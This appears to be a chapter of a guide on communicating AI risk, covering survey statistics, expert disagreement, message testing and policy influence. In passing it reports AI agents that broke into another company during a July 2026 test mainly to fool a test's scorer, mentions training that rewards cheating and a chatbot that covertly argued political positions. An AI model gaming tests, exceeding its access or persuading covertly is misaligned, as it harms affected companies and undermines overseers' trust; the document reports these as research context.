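An experiment on AI and the environment suggests that the speaker may matter less than the polls imply. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Two texts described how AI could save energy, and two described how much it uses. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet.

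Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved the rating compared with that group.

| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message moved opinion by about 50 points, compared with at most 2 points for changing the messenger. Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger had a statistically significant effect on only one of the outcomes they measured, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. They also cite a 2019 study of home heating in which the choice among four messengers, who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, had no effect either.

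The experiment is good evidence that communicators shouldn't delay their work to find the ideal scientist when a competent journalist is available. It is weaker evidence about company heads, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither messenger was selling AI. A fairer test for this subject would compare a scientist with the chief executive of an AI company.

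The type of claim may matter too. People can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but not the chance of human extinction. When people can't check a claim, they have more reason to consider who is making it. The experiment also used a brief written text, so it can't show how an audience would react to a speaker they could see and question.

The negative texts also changed opinions beyond their own subject. People who read about AI's energy use rated AI's effect on humanity about 10 points lower than people who read nothing. A speaker who talks only about electricity may therefore make people more pessimistic about AI as a whole without giving them any reason to expect a loss of control.

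### How to state a probability

A complete statement of risk names the event, the period, any conditions, and the person or group who made the estimate. "There is a 10% chance that AI kills us all" sounds precise but gives only the event and a probability.

Researchers' public estimates often lack one of these. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two of the estimates in the table below, Geoffrey Irving's and Marcus Williams's. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

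| Estimate | Whose | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | None given | None given |
| 70% | Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| 10% | Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | Human extinction | Within a decade | None given |
| 10% | Median expert on a forecasting panel | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |

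Williams's estimate is the highest, but it is also clearer than Irving's because it includes a time period and a condition. Shortening it to "an OpenAI researcher expects extinction within three years" turns a warning about what happens without action into a prediction that nothing can prevent it. The two 10% estimates are for different events over very different periods.

A risk estimate can change a great deal depending on what it assumes. The forecasting panel's median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid but 2% if it is slow. In 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant in the slow scenario but can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. Someone who thought these two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the chance at 6%.

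Words can be even harder to interpret than numbers. The safety researcher Paul Christiano's phrase "meaningful risk", which Chivers reported in September, might suggest 1% to one listener and 30% to another. Communicators can quote the phrase and say that it has no number attached, but they shouldn't invent one.

### Why the median and the mean differ

The most-cited expert figures come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes as the largest of its kind. In one version of a question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 1,321 people answered this version. Their median answer was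 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. The mean is their sum divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot. Ten invented researchers can reproduce both figures:

0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 80%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. If the last researcher changed their answer from 80% to 20%, the mean would fall to 10.2% but the median would stay at 5%. Very low answers can't balance the high ones because no answer can be below 0%.

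Dates can produce the same pattern. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey that asked when there would be an even chance of human-level AI and let people choose any year up to 5000. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people chose very distant years and nobody could choose a year in the past.

The median describes a typical researcher's view, but not how worried the more worried half are. If a reader thought each researcher equally likely to be right, the reader's own probability would be the mean. But a careless answer of 90% counts as much in the mean as a careful one.

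The mean is more alarming than the median, so a campaigner who quotes only the mean or a company that quotes only the median gives a one-sided picture. The fairest short summary gives the median and the size of the worried minority. Grace and colleagues report that, depending on the question, 38% to 51% of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. A speaker could say, "Half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or less, but more than a third put it at 10% or more."

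The answers also varied with the wording of the question. One version asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, and the narrower one may have helped people picture how it could happen, but in either case the numbers are rough judgements.

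Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases of human extinction from which to calculate a rate, and scientists have no accepted theory for deriving one. A good record of predicting elections doesn't prove that a forecaster can judge something so rare. Communicators can accept much of this argument and still report the survey, as long as they present it as evidence of what researchers believe and not as a measurement of the danger.

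### Newer expert surveys

The 2023 figures are out of date, because the researchers answered before AI agents were in wide use. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, but still before the public learned of the July break-ins. It included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

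The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. The public's lower estimate is a useful reply to the claim that ordinary people worry about AI only because they don't understand it.

The panel's 10% and the earlier survey's 5% come from different questions, so they don't show that experts have become twice as worried. The 2023 question had no end date or condition and included permanent disempowerment even if nobody died, while the 2026 question required mass death. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus answered a third question. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, in March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%, of which AI contributed about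 3 percentage points.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey published that autumn in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't mean more than half expect a catastrophe, because someone who puts the chance at 5% may still think it far too high to accept.

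### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about nine common claims and how well they knew the ideas behind AI safety. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, and tend to think its dangers are overstated and that someone can always switch it off. Others see advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself.

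Both groups contain knowledgeable people. Those who worried most knew more about AI safety but slightly less about practical machine learning methods. The two groups also agreed on more than public arguments suggest. Of all respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety research. Only 21% of the experts surveyed knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

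The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. In one of the main results, knowing about instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought the risks were overstated. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its safety. About a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and only around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported his study. He also had each expert read a short passage about AI, and none of the passages clearly changed their views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read the right article.

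In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They base their case on how technologies spread, not on ignorance. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, and people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to be redesigned around the motors.

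If AI spreads at a similar pace, society will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a very intelligent system has only as much power as people give it. Organisations can limit what it may access, monitor it and require a person to approve important steps. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can cause serious accidents and help criminals, but they would prepare for those harms and make society better able to recover. They oppose drastic measures, such as restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because such measures would concentrate power.

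Critics reply that AI might speed up the slow steps, for example by designing products and doing research itself. A dangerous system might also cause harm before anyone adopts it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so businesses' slow adoption of new technology offered no protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can answer that the break-in resulted from poor isolation and monitoring, which ordinary engineering can fix. The main question is therefore whether such fixes would still work on a far more capable system. Nobody has tested that, because no such system exists yet.

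A short and fair account might be, "Some computer scientists expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary rules and engineering to keep it safe. Others think a very capable system could do enormous damage before it leaves the laboratory." This is more informative than a debate between two extremes. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. An audience that heard only those two might assume experts were split into equal camps, but many answers in the 2023 survey were in between.

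### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Speakers may worry that audiences will stop listening if they admit they aren't sure. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were.

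People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and in the source. Trust fell mostly when the text described the uncertainty in words, for instance by saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. A numerical range had little or no effect on trust. A speaker should therefore say "between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question" rather than "quite a few researchers, though it's hard to be sure".

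These results are reassuring about statistics, but they only partly apply to AI risk. An unemployment figure estimates a true value, and the range shows roughly how far off the estimate might be. Uncertainty about an AI catastrophe comes mostly from disagreement among experts. In a 2020 review of studies, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of expert disagreement often had negative effects on audiences, while error ranges mostly had neutral or positive ones.

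Hiding the disagreement would still be a mistake, because the informed audience will probably hear about it from someone else. Saying only that "experts disagree about AI" suggests that nobody knows anything. Speakers can reduce the harm from disclosing the disagreement by saying what is settled and what is disputed, for example, "Experts agree that these agents broke into a company, but disagree about whether stronger ones would escape our control."

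Speakers can also sound more sure about some things than others. They can speak plainly about the break-in and about how training can reward cheating. They should sound less sure about what a much more capable system would do, and least sure about when it might arrive.

### Forecasts that missed

People often remember AI predictions that proved premature. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions. By August, five had been judged, and four had failed because events moved more slowly than predicted. These included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth came true when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

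Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the opposite pattern when he compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened as of October. The public and the superforecasters had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

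| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | They had $100 billion by July |
| The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, in about 2054 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems |

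Even very recent forecasts can fall behind AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April. Three groups forecast the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median answers were between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached 3 hours in April.

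The two records conflict less than they seem. The ledger collects the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be bold, and predictions with early dates are also judged sooner. Todd mostly scored surveys and panels, whose typical members are more cautious. He was also partly scoring his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss, though he admits several bad misses.

Forecasters can underestimate progress without underestimating danger. Todd's evidence is about test scores, revenue and mathematics, and he notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that combination of fast invention and slow economic change. But the forecasting panel's experts thought a catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If they have underestimated the pace, as earlier panels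 did, their estimate for rapid progress deserves more attention.

Sceptics have also been wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's advances in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Hinton's mistake about radiologists and Marcus's about mathematics are reasons to be careful with Hinton's dates and with confident claims about what AI can't do. Neither mistake settles whether people could lose control of AI.

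### Wording a warning with a date

The safest way to warn people is to explain why something could happen without promising a date. But dates help lawmakers decide what to do first, so communicators can't always leave them out. When they do give a date, they can also say how likely it is and what conditions it depends on.

In September, for example, Amodei warned that agents could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months without more work on safeguards. A headline such as "AI will seize the internet within a year, says Anthropic chief" would drop the condition about safeguards and present a possible ability as a certain event. If the internet still worked normally in September 2027, many readers would conclude he had been wrong, even though better safeguards might have helped or agents might have gained the ability without using it.

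A year in a title can cause the same trouble. *AI 2027* lays out a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Todd considers it one of the more accurate forecasts so far, with events moving 70–90% as quickly as it described. But Todd explains that it followed the path its authors thought most likely, not a middle estimate with equal chances of earlier and later dates. Many people who remember only the title will probably judge the whole scenario by what happens in 2027.

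Giving a probability protects a speaker from some unfair criticism. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade thinks there is a 90% chance that the decade will pass without one, so that outcome wouldn't show they were wrong. But this makes the estimate almost impossible to disprove, which sceptics may reasonably dislike. The speaker can add something people could check sooner, such as "If developers go three years without another serious escape from a test, I'll lower my estimate."

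A warning that leads people to prevent harm may later look like a false alarm. Many people remember the Year 2000 computer bug as a panic over nothing, although programmers spent years fixing software beforehand. A speaker can prepare for this by saying in advance that successful prevention would look uneventful.

The following warning gives the strength of the evidence without depending on a date:

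During a test in July 2026, AI agents broke into another company, though nobody had told them to. More capable systems might do far more damage, and people might be unable to stop them. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey, half of them put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5% or less, but more than a third put it at 10% or more. Nobody knows when it could happen, but safety rules take time to write and test, so governments should start before they know.

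## Testing whether a message works

Writers are poor judges of their own messages because they already know what they meant. Readers may misunderstand a warning, or come away frightened without having learned anything. A good test has five steps:

1. Name the aim, whether that is to inform people, worry them, win support for a policy or get them to act.
2. Choose a measure that fits the aim.
3. Check that people understand the message.
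4. Randomly assign some people to receive the message and others to a control group that doesn't, then compare their answers.
5. Ask both groups again weeks later.

### Choosing a measure

Understanding can be measured with questions that have right and wrong answers. A plain question about concern is enough to measure worry, if both groups answer the same one. A question about policy should name a specific rule and what it would cost. The best measure of action is something people do during the study, since people can easily promise to sign a petition and then forget.

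Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured action by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people who had chatted with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and people who had chatted with an AI system gave about 21 pence more. These amounts are small, but donors gave up money they could have kept.

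### Comprehension first

In political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones. People were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. A communicator who tests only whether a message persuades could therefore choose a misleading one.

A comprehension test can start with ten people thinking aloud while they read the message, as in the mental models method. A sentence that confuses one reader in four has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of confusing at least one of the ten.

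A larger group can then answer questions like these, which separate understanding from alarm:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer that is too alarming | Wrong answer that is too reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did AI agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026? | Mostly to learn how to fool a test's automatic scorer | They wanted to be free of human control | An OpenAI employee told them to |
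| Criminals have downloaded an AI model and are using it for cyberattacks. What would help? | Fixing security holes in the systems they attack | Nothing, because AI can get into any system | Asking the company to switch off their copy |
| In a 2023 survey, half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5% or less. What does this tell us? | What those researchers believed | Most researchers expect extinction | Scientists have shown that the risk is below 5% |

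The answer options should appear in random order and include "don't know". None of the questions are about feelings, so a very worried person and a very calm one can both get full marks. If a message moves people from reassuring wrong answers to alarming wrong answers, it has frightened them without informing them. The control group should answer the same questions, because some people will know the answers without reading the message.

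### What each kind of test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dial test | Which moments of a script people like or dislike | Whether they understood it or will act on it |
| Ranking, such as MaxDiff | Which of the messages tested people find most compelling | Whether any of them has an effect |
| Before-and-after survey | How much participants' answers changed | Whether the message caused the change |
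| Randomised trial | The message's average effect on the people tested | Whether other people would react in the same way |

Engagious used the first method, Trippenbach and colleagues used the second, and the Harvard event used a before-and-after survey. All three can help a campaign choose what to test next, but only a randomised trial measures the effect of the message itself.

People's answers can change between two surveys for reasons other than the message. They may think harder about the question the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to hear. Random assignment accounts for the extra thought because the control group also answers twice. Having the control group read something of similar length on another subject helps with the guessing. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so that everyone spent time in a conversation.

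### How many people to test

Suppose 50% of the control group answer a question correctly and the message would raise this to 55%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, which is the significance level. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

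Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.55. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The sum in square brackets is 0.4975, or about 0.5, so the formula gives 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,568. The trial needs roughly 1,570 people per group, or more than 3,100 in total.

The next table uses the same rounding for other effects, all starting from 50%.

| Real effect of the message | People needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 100 per group |
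|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 81% |
| 10 points | 390 | 29% |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 11% |
| 2.5 points | 6,270 | 6% |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A trial with 100 people per group would miss a real 5-point effect about nine times in ten, so a campaign might drop a message that works.

A lucky result in a small trial is misleading too. With 100 people per group, a difference has to be at least about 14 points to be statistically significant. If the real effect is 5 points, any significant effect in that direction will appear to be nearly three times the real one or more. If a campaign tests ten messages on small groups and picks the one with the best result, that message will probably have a smaller effect on the public than it did in the trial.

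Some people will also drop out before the follow-up. If 30% do, a trial that needs 1,570 people per group at the end has to start with about 2,240 per group. Dropouts can bias the result too, as may have happened at the Harvard event.

### The AI Impacts tests

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments about AI risk on around 570 Americans. They describe the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They call their work "small and scrappy", but it shows many ways that measuring beliefs about risk can go wrong.

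Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate.

In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate both times, 20% (about 100 people) raised it and 15% (about 75) lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so even the direction of the effect is a little uncertain.

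An earlier poll had given the opposite result, with 21 people lowering their estimates, seven raising them and 12 leaving them unchanged. Chance would produce such an uneven split only about 1% of the time. Each argument in that poll came with a list of counterarguments, and when Grace and Young removed these, estimates rose on average.

The counterarguments probably caused the reversal, although Grace and Young compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments. Readers saw them without any reply. At the Harvard event, where Soares could answer objections, estimates rose. That audience was very different, but a campaign could easily test whether adding replies prevents the reversal.

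The way people entered their answers also affected the results. They could type a number, move a slider or press a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used buttons gave much lower first estimates, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Buttons can hide a large change or exaggerate a small one. Someone who went from 6% to 24% would press the same button both times, but someone who went from 24% to 26% would press a different one.

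One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although only two arguments did worse at raising estimates. Some participants may have meant that they found the point about music convincing. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

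The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. The argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, with 5% as an example. Participants' own first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so for many of them the experts' figure was reassuring. A speaker who quotes the 5% median from the 2023 survey as a warning could also end up reassuring people. Only about 45 people read each argument, though, so the ranking of the eleven is very rough.

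Several lessons follow for anyone who measures beliefs about risk:

- Use the same answer format for every group and every round. A poll with buttons and a poll with sliders can differ even if opinion hasn't changed.
- Report how many people went up and how many went down as well as the average.
- Give the control group a text that has nothing to do with the danger. If their estimates rise too, the argument isn't the reason.
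- Show counterarguments to a randomly chosen half of the readers, to see whether the effect survives them.
- Don't rely on ratings of how compelling an argument is.
- Ask about concern or support for a rule too, because many people have never put a probability on extinction before and may be picking a number on the spot.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson's pilot study gave a much more impressive result than the main AI Impacts poll, in which only 20% of people raised their estimates. He had 100 Americans each read one of four pieces about the dangers of AI, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks.

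Wilson's participants may have read better material, and people can become more concerned without raising their probability estimates. But Wilson asked people how the reading had affected their concern, whereas Grace and Young compared two answers from each person. He also had no control group, and 20 of his 100 participants were friends and family, who may not have wanted to disappoint him. He concluded that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence, but his study can't show that. It also can't show which of the four readings works best, because only 25 people read each one and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

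People are bad at reporting how much their own opinions have changed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, explain that when asked how their opinion has changed, many people instead say what they think now. They call this response substitution. Someone who has worried about AI for years may answer "more concerned" after reading an article, even if the article didn't change their opinion.

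In one of their experiments, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator, and an accusation of sexual misconduct against him. When asked whether the accusation changed their support, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other people, chosen at random, rated their support after reading the description with or without the accusation. Comparing those who read the accusation with those who didn't showed that it had almost no effect on support among Democrats, most of whom would not have voted for him anyway, but lowered Republicans' support by about 2 points on a seven-point scale.

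Across 20 such comparisons, questions about change got the direction of the effect wrong 12 times, which is no better than chance. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* confirms the figure of 12.

A randomised trial avoids the problem, but it can't measure the effect of news that most people have already heard. In that case, Graham and Coppock recommend asking two questions. A pollster could ask, "How concerned are you about AI agents?" and then, "Suppose you had never heard about the Hugging Face break-in. How would you have answered?" The difference between the two answers measures how much people believe the news changed their opinion. This format got the direction of the effect wrong in only three of the 20 comparisons.

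Using the pair of questions usually gives smaller effects too. After a new COVID variant appeared, SurveyMonkey found that when asked directly, 39% of people said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% when they answered the pair of questions.

The two formats can even give opposite results. *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,011 Americans after Donald Trump's June 2023 indictment over classified documents. Asked directly, 43% of Republican primary voters said the indictment made them more likely to vote for him, and 16% said less likely. In the paired questions, they put their chance of voting for him 1.6 points lower than it would have been without the indictment.

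People can still misjudge what they would have thought. In the Cornish experiment, Republicans' answers to the paired questions implied a fall in support about half as large as the real one. Paired questions are a reasonable substitute for a trial only when a trial is impossible.

### How long effects last

Much of a persuasive message's effect seems to wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, and 2,782 rated the same policies again. Among them, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the fundraisers nor the AI system had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

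These conversations were about British policy issues and a charity, so warnings about AI may fade faster or slower. Lasting effects are also hard to measure. If a 5-point shift faded as much as the AI system's effect did, about 0.7 points would remain, and a trial would need around 80,000 people per group to detect them. A follow-up that finds no effect may therefore have missed a small one. Asking people again after a few weeks as well as after several months gives a better chance of detecting the decline. The follow-up should also repeat the comprehension questions, because people may forget the explanation but remain afraid.

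People have to notice a message for repetition to help. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued for or against universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

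The main reason may be that most people never brought the subject up. Only 44% of the 1,422 people in the covert group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side. If the chatbot affected only those people, its average effect on them was about 2 points (1 ÷ 0.44), still far below 21. The researchers had planned a second follow-up survey but did not run it, so the experiment can't show how long either effect lasted. It does show why a campaign should record how many people saw its message, since good wording can't affect people who never read it.

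### Film, video and books

Campaigners often prefer video to text, and some evidence supports this preference. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, showed videos or articles about AI risk to 500 Americans and Dutch people. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

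The study had no control group and did not measure how long the change lasted. The videos and articles also had different speakers and arguments, so the format may not explain the difference in results. A fairer test would use the same words in both.

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) describes an experiment on international relations. Each participant received an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated pictures, the long text alone or a short text. The video didn't provoke the strongest emotions, although the researchers had expected it to. A professional film might do better, but a campaign with little money shouldn't assume that turning its leaflet into an AI-generated video will help.

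Videos can also change what people think AI is. In an experiment with 470 people, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presenting language models as companions changed viewers' beliefs about the models' mental abilities, which can include having intentions or feeling tired. A film about loss of control could raise concern by leading viewers to think that AI has feelings, so anyone testing such a film should ask viewers afterward whether they think this.

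Asking people how a film changed them can also overstate its effect. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of research for animal advocates, found that documentaries about meat look much less effective in experiments than in surveys that ask viewers to look back. Some films make viewers want to eat less meat, but the evidence that viewers then eat less is mixed. Viewers of a film about AI may likewise intend to write to their representative and never do it.

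A trial of a television drama is a better model for testing a film. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* randomly assigned people to watch or not watch an episode of *Madam Secretary* about climate change. It measured the beliefs of 1,014 people beforehand, straight after the episode, three to five days later and after seven to ten days. A similar trial of an AI film would not be hard to run, but it should follow people for longer than ten days.

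*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, would be a good candidate for testing. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes it as a film for people who occasionally use a chatbot but don't know why the technology is controversial, which is close to the informed audience. No trial seems to have measured its effect on viewers, and ticket sales and view counts can't show what they learned.

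There is even less evidence on books. The Harvard event tested a conversation with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not the book. People who read a whole book, like those who attended the event, have usually chosen to learn about the subject. To avoid this selection bias, researchers could offer a free copy to a randomly chosen half of a sample, then compare everyone in the two halves, including those who didn't read it.

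### Signs of failure

Some results should make a communicator rewrite a message even if the headline figure looks good.

- **Concern rises while accuracy falls.** Suppose 50% of the control group are very concerned and 40% can explain why the July agents broke in. Among people who received the message, 60% are very concerned but only 30% can explain it. The message has failed anyone whose aim was to inform, and its readers may feel misled when they learn the facts.
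- **The effect vanishes after a counterargument.** This may mean that the message relied on people not having heard the other side. Adding the objection and an honest reply is the obvious first repair. If the effect still vanishes, the argument may simply be weak.
- **Only people who were already convinced respond.** To find out, researchers have to ask about concern before anyone sees the message, then compare its effect on worried and unworried people. That takes a large sample. If half the participants are worried, a trial with 1,570 people per group can reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points between the two effects. Persuasion doesn't have to stop at sympathisers, though. Among people who opposed a policy in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system.
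- **People say the message changed their minds, but their answers match the control group's.** They may have liked it, or wanted to be polite. Neither is a reason to spend money on sending it to a million people.

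## How public understanding reaches law and policy

About eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but Congress has not passed a law on the safety of the most powerful models. Public opinion can influence the law through elections, ballot measures, organised groups and polls that lawmakers read. Each route gives some people's views more weight than others'.

### Polls and lobbying

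Lawmakers respond to polls they see. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008, when the state legislature was about to vote on a spending plan (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). They surveyed residents and gave randomly chosen legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

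Without such results, lawmakers may misjudge what voters think. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that many were wrong about their constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate.

AI companies have many chances to supply that information. *The AI midterms have already begun*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that in one quarter of 2025 Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. These totals cover lobbying on all issues, and the companies don't all want the same laws.

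Groups can also make support look deeper than it is. Transformer found that Build American AI, which promotes the industry's case, had spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to build its list of 500,000 supporters. A lawmaker can't tell from such a list how many people on it would change their vote over AI.

One lawmaker can sometimes influence AI policy more than any poll. In mid-2025, Senate Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise, then abandoned it within 24 hours, and the plan collapsed. She had a specific reason to object because her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices.

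### Why agreement is often not enough

The best-known study of public influence on American policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 proposed policy changes from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each happened within four years. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of wealthy Americans and interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no influence of their own.

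Other political scientists think this is too bleak. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham and colleagues found that middle-income and rich Americans disagreed on only about a tenth of the same proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often. Paul Burstein concluded in a 2003 review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy even when organised groups were active.

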